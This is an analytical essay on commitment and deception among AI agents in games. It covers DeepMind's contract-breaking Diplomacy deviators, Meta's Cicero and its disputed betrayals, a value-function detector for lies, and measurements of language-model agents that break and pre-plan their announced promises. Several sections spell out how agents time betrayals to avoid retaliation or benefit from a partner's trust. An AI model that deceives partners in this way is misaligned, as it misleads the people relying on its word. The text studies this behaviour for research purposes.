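The folk theorem is a general result about repeated games, named for having circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. In its basic form, it applies to players who can see each other's past moves. For any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than it could guarantee itself alone, some equilibrium produces those payoffs if the players are patient enough.

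In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 point per round by always defecting, so permanent cooperation at 3 points each qualifies. Much less attractive arrangements also qualify. Suppose both players promise to cooperate in every round, but Row breaks the promise every second round and Column tolerates it because retaliating would lead to permanent defection. Row averages 4 points and Column 1.5, which is still more than the 1 point Column can guarantee itself. If both have a $\delta$ of at least 0.85, neither gains by departing from this pattern. Row breaks half of its promises but doesn't deceive Column, which knows exactly when Row will cheat. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

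The theorem does not establish which of these equilibria players will reach, or whether agents that learn by trial and error will reach any of them. An agent gains from cooperating only if its partner's next move depends on whether the agent has cheated. At the start of training, agents act almost at random, so their moves don't depend on what their partners did. Against a partner that cooperates half the time regardless, defecting earns 3 points per round on average and cooperating earns 1.5. Both agents therefore have an incentive to defect before either has learned to punish a breach. Once both defect, if only one tries cooperating, its reward falls from 1 to 0.

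People can also drift away from the better equilibrium. In Charness's stag hunts without messages, players chose stag 55 to 60% of the time in the first two rounds but 35 to 40% in the last two. When one player could make a promise before choosing, both players in the pair chose stag 86% of the time.

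## Contract-breaking and punishment in DeepMind's Diplomacy agents

In the board game Diplomacy, the gain and the risk from breaking an agreement change from turn to turn, so an agent can wait until betrayal is to its advantage. This differs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where every breach gains a player the same 2 points and risks the same future cooperation. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues built agents that make agreements in this game, then tested what happens when some of them can break those agreements.

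### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on a map divided into provinces. Thirty-four provinces contain supply centres, which let their owner maintain more armies and fleets. A player who owns more than half of the centres wins. Each turn, the players negotiate, secretly write orders for all their units, and reveal the orders at the same time. There are no dice, and every unit is equally strong.

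Because of this equality, players often need each other's help. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to do the same, so neither gets in. If a French army in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles, the support fails and France doesn't get in.

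Germany therefore has a reason to ask Italy for that attack. Italy can agree and then send its army elsewhere, and Germany will find out only when everyone reveals their orders. The rules don't enforce agreements, so the negotiation is cheap talk. The game is mixed-motive because only one player can win outright, but any two can cooperate to improve their chances at the expense of the other five.

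### Agents that agree on contracts

The agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained played a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. They first learned to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of every possible set of orders, and a value function, which estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. To choose its orders, an agent draws some candidates from its policy and simulates the other players' orders $M$ times. It then picks the candidate $c$ with the highest average chance of winning after one turn:

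$$\hat{Q}_i(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_i(s_{c,m})$$

Here $s_{c,m}$ is the position that results if agent $i$ plays $c$ and the others play their $m$-th simulated orders, and $V_i$ is agent $i$'s estimated chance of winning from there.

Kramár and colleagues let these agents make contracts about the coming turn. A contract between agents $i$ and $j$ is a pair of restricted action sets,

$$D = (R_i, R_j)$$

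where $R_i$ contains the orders that $i$ may still give and $R_j$ those that $j$ may still give. For example, a contract might forbid Red to move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and require Green to move its unit from Brest to Gascony. An agent that honours the contract chooses only from its permitted orders and assumes in its simulations that its partner will do the same.

The agents negotiated under one of two protocols. In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only available contract is peace. It bars each side from moving into a province the other occupies, from entering or holding a supply centre the other owns, and from helping anyone else do so. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract, and proposes peace if the contract raises its chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it.

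In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every order that both sides will give. Each agent can propose one contract to each of the others, and then chooses a single contract from all those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a one-sided proposal will probably fail. The agents therefore look for deals using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains:

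$$(d_i - d_i^0)(d_j - d_j^0)$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two agents' chances of winning under the contract, and $d_i^0$ and $d_j^0$ are their chances without it. Suppose their chances without a contract are 10% and 20%. If one contract raises them to 17% and 21%, the product of the gains is 7 × 1 = 7. If another raises them to 14% and 23%, the product is 4 × 3 = 12. The agents prefer the second contract because its gains are more balanced, even though the total gain is smaller. An agent's chances without the contract also depend on what it could get by making a contract with someone else, which the agents estimate by simulating the other negotiations.

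When contracts were binding, these negotiators won more often than silent agents that chose their moves in the same way, up to 2.49 times as often in the Propose-Choose protocol and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

### What happened when contracts stopped binding

Kramár and colleagues then introduced two kinds of agent that could break contracts. Both negotiate exactly as the honest agents do. The Simple Deviator then ignores any contract it has made and chooses its orders as if there were none. The Conditional Deviator takes advantage of the contract by assuming that its partner will keep it. It finds its best orders of any kind, $c^*$, and its best orders that respect all its contracts, $c'$, and compares them:

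$$\phi = \hat{Q}_i(c^*) - \hat{Q}_i(c')$$

This difference, $\phi$, is the agent's estimate of its deviation gain. The agent breaks the contract whenever $\phi$ is above zero, even if the breach would raise its chance of winning only from 20% to 20.1%.

The Simple Deviator had a clear advantage over honest negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as they did. The honest agents kept their side of every contract and, because they were designed to trust other agents, went on making new contracts with those that had just cheated them.

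Nothing in the Conditional Deviator's objective favours breaking promises. Like the honest negotiator, the agent maximizes its chance of winning, but it lacks the rule that limits the honest negotiator to permitted orders. In this set-up, the designers therefore had to add honesty. Kramár and colleagues wrote both deviators' rules by hand, so the experiment does not show that agents discover betrayal through training.

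The deviators break their commitments but do not make them insincerely, although Kramár and colleagues describe them as making false promises. When a deviator accepts a contract, it evaluates the deal on the assumption that both sides will keep it, and it looks for a profitable breach only afterwards. It also does not choose a contract for the false belief it will create. A more capable agent might plan the breach in advance and choose the contract to mislead its partner, for example by proposing a joint attack to draw the partner's armies away from home.

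The Conditional Deviator is also short-sighted. Its value function comes from games without negotiation, so it evaluates only the position on the board and ignores which agents have broken agreements. The deviator therefore counts the gain from a breach but not the cooperation it may lose or the retaliation it may provoke. This did not hurt its results against partners that never reacted to breaches.

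### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Both kinds of defensive agent behave like honest negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them, and they hold the breach against that partner for the rest of the game. Binary Negotiators refuse all further contracts with the cheat. Sanctioning Agents try to make it lose. After agent $j$ has cheated agent $i$, a Sanctioning Agent chooses its orders to maximize

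$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much it cares about hurting the cheat. Kramár and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose one set of orders would leave the victim with a 20% chance of winning and the cheat with 30%, while another would leave them with 17% and 22%. The scores are −10 and −5, so the victim picks the second. It gives up 3 percentage points of its own chance to take 8 from the cheat.

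Shunning greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and in some line-ups eliminated it, but deviators could still win more often than Binary Negotiators when there were few Binary Negotiators in the game. Sanctioning worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, deviators won much less often than Sanctioning Agents did. A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract whenever it expects even a slight gain, so it tends to turn other agents against it early, when they still have many turns to hurt it.

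Both defences preserve the benefits of negotiation among honest players, because defensive agents treat each other as ordinary negotiators do. But each agent reacts only to breaches of its own contracts, so a deviator that has broken a contract with France can still make one with Turkey, even though Turkey saw the same orders.

### A deviator that picks its moment

An agent can surprise each Sanctioning Agent only once, so the timing matters. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until a turn when the deviation gain $\phi$ is above one threshold and the other players' power to retaliate, $\psi$, is below another. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

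To calculate $\psi$, the agent considers the position after its planned breach and finds the contract partner $j$ with the best chance of winning. It then takes

$$\psi = \min(V_j,\; 1 - V_i - V_j)$$

If $V_j$ is low, even the strongest partner is too weak to do much harm. The other term is the remaining players' combined chance of winning. If that is low, the partner is the deviator's only serious rival and would probably be working against the deviator anyway. For example, if the deviator would have a 60% chance of winning, its strongest partner 30% and everyone else 10%, then $\psi$ is 0.10.

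These two measurements correspond roughly to the two sides of the condition for keeping a promise in a repeated game. $\phi$ is the gain from deviating, and $\psi$ stands in for the later loss. The Learned Deviator uses a threshold for each measurement rather than calculating whether the gain exceeds the loss. Kramár and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, with one deviator playing six Sanctioning Agents, and kept the pair with which the deviator won most often.

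| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Deviator's win rate in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Deviator's wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent's | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

The best-performing deviator thus kept nearly all its contracts and broke them only when most of the game was over. Its overall advantage was tiny. Seven equally good players would each win about 14.3% of games, and a 1.7% advantage over the others would raise the deviator's share to about 14.5%. Even this may be an overestimate, because selecting the best of many pairs of thresholds favours lucky results. Kramár and colleagues ran a little over 40,000 games for each pair, which by a rough calculation leaves a margin of error of nearly 3% either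 way.

The win rate of about 53% after a breach does not measure how much the breach helped. The two terms in $\psi$ add up to $1 - V_i$, so $\psi$ is always low when the deviator is close to winning. Many of its betrayals probably came in games it would have won anyway.

The share of contracts kept is also an incomplete measure of honesty. An agent could make three peace contracts a turn for 100 turns, break one of them to win the game, and still have kept 99.7%. It could do this in every game with the same high average, though the Learned Deviator betrayed no one in most games. An observer could learn little from most of those contracts about what the agent would do when the stakes are high, as with the early true reports in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment.

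### Why trust did not unravel

Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, but an agent that is about to win, or whose partners can no longer hurt it, is much like a player in a known last round. If the others could foresee its betrayal, they would have less reason to trust it the turn before, and so on back through the game, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end.

This did not happen in the experiment because the Sanctioning Agents could not anticipate a breach. They kept making contracts with a player that was about to win, and they never broke one themselves. The late betrayals are therefore the best response Kramár and colleagues found against opponents that could not adapt.

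Experiments with people suggest what might happen if everyone could learn. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which people played many repeated games with a known last round. Participants gradually learned to cooperate until some late round and then defect, much as the Learned Deviator does. With further experience, they began defecting in earlier rounds. This change could be very slow, though, and in simulations of much longer play some cooperation survived where the payoffs favoured it.

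Human Diplomacy players sometimes betray their partners sooner. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games and identified friendships from the support that players gave each other's units. A friendship that had lasted two seasons, or half-years of game time, had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten or more. Shortly before a betrayal, the betrayer's messages tended to be more positive than those of players in comparable lasting friendships. The contracts of DeepMind's agents contain no such clues, so a partner can judge only by past moves and the position on the board.

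### What the deviator could not learn

Kramár and colleagues tuned only the deviator's two thresholds and kept its policy, value function and way of negotiating fixed. The deviator could therefore choose when to betray a partner but could not learn to prepare the betrayal, for instance by offering contracts that left the partner exposed or by keeping some allies loyal while it attacked another. Dishonesty brought almost no benefit under the best thresholds they found, but an agent whose moves and negotiation were trained together might benefit more.

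Breaches were also always visible. Every player sees all the orders after each turn, and a contract lists exactly which orders are allowed, so nobody misses a breach or punishes an innocent partner. Promises in ordinary language are often vaguer. Even with these contracts, an agent can betray a partner without breaching a contract, because each one lasts only one turn. It can move its armies to the border under a peace contract, then attack after declining to renew the contract. The partner knows before writing its orders that the contract has ended, so the attacker loses some of the surprise.

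### Who pays for the punishment?

A Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its own chance of winning to reduce a cheat's. In the example above, the victim loses 3 percentage points and the cheat loses 8. Since the players' chances add up to 100%, the other five gain 11 points between them. The threat of punishment protects the victim only before the breach. Afterwards, an agent that maximized only its chance of winning this game would choose the orders that gave it a 20% chance instead of punishing the cheat, so Kramár and colleagues had to build punishment into the agents' objective.

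If the Sanctioning Agents could change their behaviour, they might stop punishing, or start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities and concluded that the honest population is only near equilibrium, meaning that an agent could still gain a little by switching. Embrey and colleagues note that game theorists have shown cooperation can last in a game of known length if players accept almost the best possible payoff. But reinforcement learning keeps optimizing for higher reward, and may not stop at that point. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) acknowledge in their summary of the study, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, that such incentives could gradually erode cooperation.

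Other experiments also found that agents do not readily learn to punish on their own. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave several kinds of learning agent an action that fined another player but also reduced the punisher's own reward. In four simple games without promises, most of the agents did not learn to use it effectively. Tang and colleagues got much better results by making punishment a fixed rule. Each agent first trained a network to recognize which actions by others would hurt it most, then fined those actions automatically, and did so less often if the fines had no effect.

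That rule worked only if the agents punished the right actions. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, the group's total reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in a coin-collecting game and from 439 to 61 in a berry-gathering game. Kramár's agents didn't face this problem because their contracts defined exactly what counted as a breach.

Language models may not punish sensibly either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which language-model agents contributed to a common pool and could then pay to punish each other. The option to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. The agents punished the wrong players, and the punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next.

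## Cicero: honest training data and broken alliances

DeepMind's agents could agree only on formal contracts. Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, negotiated in ordinary English with people who did not know it was a program. Its designers tried to make it honest, but critics later found exchanges in its games that look like planned betrayals. Judging these exchanges requires knowing how Cicero produced its messages, which *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail.

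### From plans to messages

Cicero combined a planner, which chose moves, with a language model, which wrote messages. The language model learned first from internet text and then from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 online games. It learned to predict what a human player would write and received no reward for messages that helped to win. Reinforcement learning trained only the planner's models, in games without conversation, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation.

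To predict what the other players would do, the planner assumed that each of them maximizes

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

$\pi_i$ is player $i$'s policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected score. The policy $\tau_i$ imitates what people do in the same position after the same conversation, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the prediction follows $\tau_i$. Agents trained purely by self-play had done badly with human partners because they had learned conventions people did not share.

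Promises entered the calculation through $\tau_i$. People who have just agreed to support an attack usually do so, and the planner therefore expected it of them, unless keeping the promise would hurt them badly. Cicero chose its own move $a_i$ to maximize

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i)$$

with $\lambda = 0.003$. The second term gave Cicero a slight reason to keep its word. Suppose that people who had written what Cicero just wrote would keep the promise 90% of the time and attack 1% of the time. The term then favours keeping the promise by $0.003 \times \ln 90$, or about 0.0135. All seven players' scores add up to 1, so an average player gets 0.143, and an attack that raised Cicero's expected score by more than 0.0135 would win out. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator broke a contract for any gain at all, and Cicero needed only a little more.

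The planner controlled the language model through "intents", which were planned moves for Cicero and for the player receiving the message. Cicero's own intent was always the move it currently planned to play. The recipient's intent was the move, among those the player might plausibly make, that was best for Cicero. The language model then wrote a message consistent with both intents, such as a request for support into Bulgaria.

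### What the honesty measures covered

To teach the language model to match words to moves, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the moves they implied. If they had used the moves players went on to make, players who promised support and then attacked would have taught the model to promise support when planning an attack. Instead, they trained a second model to infer the moves from the conversation, and left out the 5% of turns in which the sender had most likely lied. A turn counted as suspicious if the recipient was likely to begin the next turn with a message like "you lied to me last turn".

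Park and colleagues write in *AI Deception* that Meta trained Cicero on this "truthful" subset, but according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Meta used the subset to train the model that labelled the messages. The model that wrote Cicero's messages still learned from human lies, each labelled with the moves it described. This worked fairly well. Experts judged 93% of the messages written from intents to be consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a model that saw the board but no intents.

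A filter then removed messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely. The researchers calibrated it on 1,013 messages from an early version, 20 of which contradicted the plan. It caught 65% of those and removed 24% of the others. At these rates, just under 1% of the messages that passed would still contradict the plan. Cicero sent about 130 messages a game, so about one per game would do so.

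All of this tied Cicero's messages to the move it planned for the current turn when it wrote them. Cicero replanned every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan, whether or not it had told anyone about the change. It did not plan later turns. Its intents for those turns came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year reflected what people tend to say in such a position.

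The measures also did not require Cicero to volunteer information, and one filter discouraged it from doing so. For each of eight candidate messages, the planner estimated how the recipient would respond and what Cicero's planned move would then be worth. If the estimates differed enough, which the researchers expected about 15% of the time, the filter discarded the three lowest-scoring messages. It was meant to stop Cicero from announcing an attack to its target. A friendly message that left the target unprepared would tend to score higher than a frank warning, so here the pursuit of a higher score did influence what Cicero said. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, acknowledged on Reddit, where the team posted as MetaAI_Official, that Cicero "might strategically withhold details of its plans" from a player it meant to attack.

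Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the team, told Vice (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*) that Cicero usually answered direct questions honestly. He also said that it played better when it did not lie, even if that meant telling its victims that it was attacking them. The evidence for this is thin, because his colleague Emily Dinan wrote in the same Reddit session that the team had not tested a version without intents in games against people, so nobody had measured how the link between words and plans affected its score.

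### Forty online games

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The researchers told the other players only afterwards that they had played with an AI.

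Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero had reached human-level play while keeping its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, who had earlier led the study of negotiators that feigned interest in worthless items, made a stronger claim. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes him as saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", although "sometimes it changes its mind".

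### The promise to England

Park and colleagues disputed this after reading the transcripts. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to support England against any invader there. Once England accepted the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had Cicero's support.

The promise appears insincere. Park and colleagues argue that a later change of plan cannot explain it, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before approaching England.

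In December 2022, eight months before Park and colleagues published their view, the team had already given its general view in the Reddit session as MetaAI_Official. Alexander Miller wrote that Cicero might change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Goff agreed that it only ever "lied" by accident. He said one could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

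The order of the messages does not exclude this as firmly as Park and colleagues suggest. Cicero's planner started afresh after every message, so a plan agreed with Germany did not bind it. Cicero could have planned the attack, switched to supporting England while the two were talking, and switched back when it returned to Germany. Each message would then have matched Cicero's plan at the time, and the result would be a broken commitment. The remark about what England believed does not rule this out either, because the language model had access to Cicero's conversations with all six players and could describe England's mistake no matter when it arose.

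The design could also have produced the promise without two reversals, which may seem unlikely in such a short exchange. The message may have contradicted Cicero's plan and passed the filter, which missed about a third of such cases. Or Cicero may have had no plan that the promise could match, since the promise was conditional on an invasion and may have concerned a later turn. A promise made without a plan is still insincere on Marsili's definition, because the speaker does not intend to keep it, but no part of the system would have chosen it in order to betray England.

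A sincere promise could also give the planner a reason to break it. The planner predicted England's moves partly from England's conversation with Cicero, and accounted for England not knowing what Cicero had agreed with others. If Cicero promised support, the planner would predict that England would act as players do after such a promise, perhaps by leaving the North Sea lightly defended. That would make the attack with Germany more valuable. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator similarly profited from its partners' trust.

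We could tell which of these explanations is right from a log of Cicero's intent when it wrote to England. Goff gave no such log for this exchange, and Park and colleagues based their argument on the messages. The transcript is good evidence that Cicero misled England and took advantage of it, but much weaker evidence that Cicero made the promise for that purpose.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later commentary on the dispute, grants that Cicero's plan could have changed between all these messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. It argues that the test is whether the words and moves together look strategically deceptive and harm another player. That is the right test from England's point of view, but the cause matters for preventing a repeat. Matching Cicero's messages more strictly to its current plans would stop insincere promises, but not promises it breaks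 because its plans later change. Preventing those would require Cicero to stick to the plans it announces or tell its partner when they change.

Cicero's success also does not show that its mixture of honesty and deception was close to the best possible, although the commentary infers that it must have been. Cicero did not learn to write messages from the results of games, so nothing adjusted the amount of deception towards whatever wins most.

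### A demilitarized zone, a pact and a girlfriend

In another exchange from *AI Deception*, Cicero, again as France, agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. This looks like a broken commitment. Such agreements usually cover several turns, while Cicero planned only one. An agreement could affect later plans only through the text of the conversation, which slightly changed the predictions of the imitation policy $\tau_i$. As Dinan explained on Reddit, the models had access to only the last few turns of messages, so they eventually lost older agreements.

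The same limits could explain why Cicero, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. This explanation may be false, because the planner passed moves to the language model but not its reasons for them, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that intents could not control explanations. Cicero may simply have written what a human player would say after a betrayal.

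Cicero's planner also did not account for the trust it would lose. Bakhtin and colleagues state that it considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model their effect on longer relationships. Brown said that the human data helped it anticipate retaliation, but its value function had learned from games without conversation, where players can resent an attack but cannot make promises to each other.

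In the last episode, Cicero told an outright lie about a fact. After a ten-minute breakdown, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The lie more likely came from imitation. According to the supplement, the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because human players often chat about theirs, and the researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The answer may have been useful, but there is no evidence that Cicero gave it for that reason.

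### Games against people who expected an AI

A handful of transcripts cannot show how often Cicero misled people. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew that some opponents were AI. They entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, then labeled each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie.

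Cicero's messages had no such labels, so the researchers compared promises with moves. They trained a program to translate messages into game orders and flagged a broken commitment whenever a player's final orders left out a move it had promised. They counted persuasion as successful if a player adopted a suggested move that it had not originally planned.

| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
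|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People thus broke their word more often than Cicero did and were better at persuading each other. The rates are unreliable, though. Only about half of the flagged messages were broken commitments, and the program missed 29% of the real ones. It also could not detect a betrayed alliance unless someone had promised a specific move, and it treated a sincere change of plan like a planned betrayal. The comparison supports the claim that Cicero was less treacherous than people, but does not show that Cicero never made an insincere promise.

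The players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from people. They were poor judges, though, and correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that people told each other. They also told Cicero 273 lies, which made up about 5% of their messages to it, compared with about 2% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they thought it would not hold grudges.

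Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Because it occupied 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. Its advantage is clearer in the average number of supply centres held at the end, which was higher for Cicero with each of the seven powers.

To find out how much of this strength came from talk, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play 180 games among themselves, with three copies able to send messages and four not. The three used Cicero's normal language, sent only messages about game moves, or sent random messages from old human games. The best condition added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

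These results suggest that Cicero won mainly through strategy and that any deception contributed little. They are less conclusive about games with people, because human allies might stop cooperating with a player who sends nonsense. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, called Cicero's talk "garbage" that did not reflect what it was doing. The low rate of broken commitments does not support this claim for specific promised moves, though much of Cicero's talk may have been too vague to check.

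### Offers that are too good to be true

Cicero's value function can also help people to spot deception. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used it to check proposals in which one player asks another to make the move $x^*$ and promises to make $y^*$ in return. Let $x$ and $y$ be the moves that the recipient and the proposer might make instead, and let $V_R$ and $V_P$ be their expected scores, given the recipient's move and then the proposer's. The method calculates three quantities:

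$$\text{bait} = V_R(x^*, y^*) - V_R(x, y^*)$$

$$\text{switch} = V_R(x^*, y^*) - V_R(x^*, y)$$

$$\text{edge} = V_P(x^*, y) - V_P(x, y)$$

Bait is what the recipient would gain by following an honest proposal. Switch is what the recipient would lose if it followed the proposal and the proposer broke the promise. Edge is what a proposer that plans to break its promise would gain if the recipient followed the proposal. Suppose the recipient's expected score is 0.26 if both follow the proposal, 0.20 if only the proposer does, and 0.12 if only the recipient does. The bait is 0.06 and the switch is 0.14. If the recipient's compliance would raise the proposer's score from 0.18 to 0.25, the edge is 0.07.

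A small neural network combined these numbers with the text of the message. The researchers trained it on human games whose players had marked their own lies, then tested it on 1,000 other messages, 80 of them lies. It caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm, for a precision of 95% and a recall of 24%. Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, was given the board position and Cicero's predicted orders. It caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of the flagged messages were lies.

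With only 20 warnings, the true precision could plausibly range from about 75% to nearly 100%. In a larger set of games with both people and Cicero, reviewers compared the flagged promises with the players' final orders and found 73% of the warnings correct. This check could confirm that a player had broken a promise, but not that the player already planned to break it when making it.

The method could not have detected 41 of the 61 lies it missed in the first test, because they did not propose specific moves for the value function to evaluate. These included false excuses and feigned loyalty. Correcting the translations of the other messages by hand raised recall only to 30%.

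The only false alarm in that test was a proposal from Germany to Russia, in which Germany kept its promise even though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. The method estimates how much a player would gain from deception, so it can flag honest players who would gain a lot by cheating. Wongkamjan and colleagues propose using the warnings to make people pause before accepting an offer, but they have not tested whether this helps players in live games.

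## What language models do with promises and private information

Cicero's planner chose its moves, and a separate language model wrote its messages. In more recent experiments, a single general-purpose language model does both. Researchers describe a game to it in words and tell it to get the highest payoff it can, without training it on the game.

These experiments can show whether a model misleads others without being told to, and whether it does so more often when deception raises its payoff. They cannot show that reward produced the behaviour, because the payoff is only a number in the prompt and never changes the model. A model that breaks a promise may have worked out that doing so raises its payoff, but it may also be imitating how people write about such games or repeating a habit from earlier training. The buyers and sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit could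 be compared with their untrained versions. Without such training, the most useful comparison here is between the same model's behaviour in different games.

### Plans, announcements and actions

We would need a log of Cicero's plans to judge whether its promise to England was insincere. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept such a log for the agents in *When Agents Lie*. In each round, five agents privately wrote down what they planned to do and what they planned to announce. They then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Their next planning prompt included these ratings.

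Comparing the three records shows whether a broken promise was already insincere when the agent made it, or was sincere and later dropped.

The Diner's Dilemma, for example, is a prisoner's dilemma in which five agents split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish brings the diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, of which the diner pays 1.2. The diner therefore gains 3.8 whatever the others order, and each of the others loses 1.2. But everyone gets 2 if all order the expensive dish, compared with 3 if all order the cheap one.

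Shi and colleagues tested three models in six games. Groups of five copies of a model played each game 20 times, with 10 rounds each time. The table shows the share of announcements that the agents broke and, in brackets, the share of those breaches that the agent had already planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
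| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: overfishing leaves everyone with nothing | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must give up a reward or all who refuse lose | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods: contributions grow, but everyone shares them | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
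| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for one model, but the 0% is Claude's rate and the 98.6% is Llama's. Each model's rate still varied greatly between games, so no single number describes how honest a model is.

Incentives explain part of this variation. In Weakest Link, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. An agent that plans an effort of 2 gets 2 as long as the others do at least as much, so it gains nothing by talking them into doing more. The three models broke 13% of their announcements in this game on average, compared with 74% in the Diner's Dilemma, where an agent that orders the expensive dish benefits when the others order the cheap one.

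Incentives do not fully explain why agents break their commitments. In the first round of Weakest Link, GPT-5.2 agents broke 57% of their announcements and earned 0.38 on average, although each could have earned 5. Claude agents announced their efforts truthfully and earned the full 5 in every round.

Across all the games, agents had planned about four in five of the breaches before they made the announcement. The main exceptions come from games where it makes sense to react to others. For example, an agent that promises to volunteer may decide it is no longer needed after a later speaker makes the same promise. Agents also sometimes lied about their plans but then did what they had announced, as Claude did in 22% of its El Farol turns.

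Plans written before the announcements are good but imperfect evidence of insincerity. The instructions asked for the planned action and the planned announcement as separate items, which may have suggested to the models that the two could differ. Later prompts repeated the plan, which made the agent more likely to follow it. The written plan may also not reflect the computation that produced the choice, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

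### Broken promises that harm nobody

GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke almost the same share of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2. The Llama agents did the reverse, so each earned 2.99 on average. A Llama agent that broke its announcement lowered its own payoff by 3.8 and raised every other diner's by 1.2.

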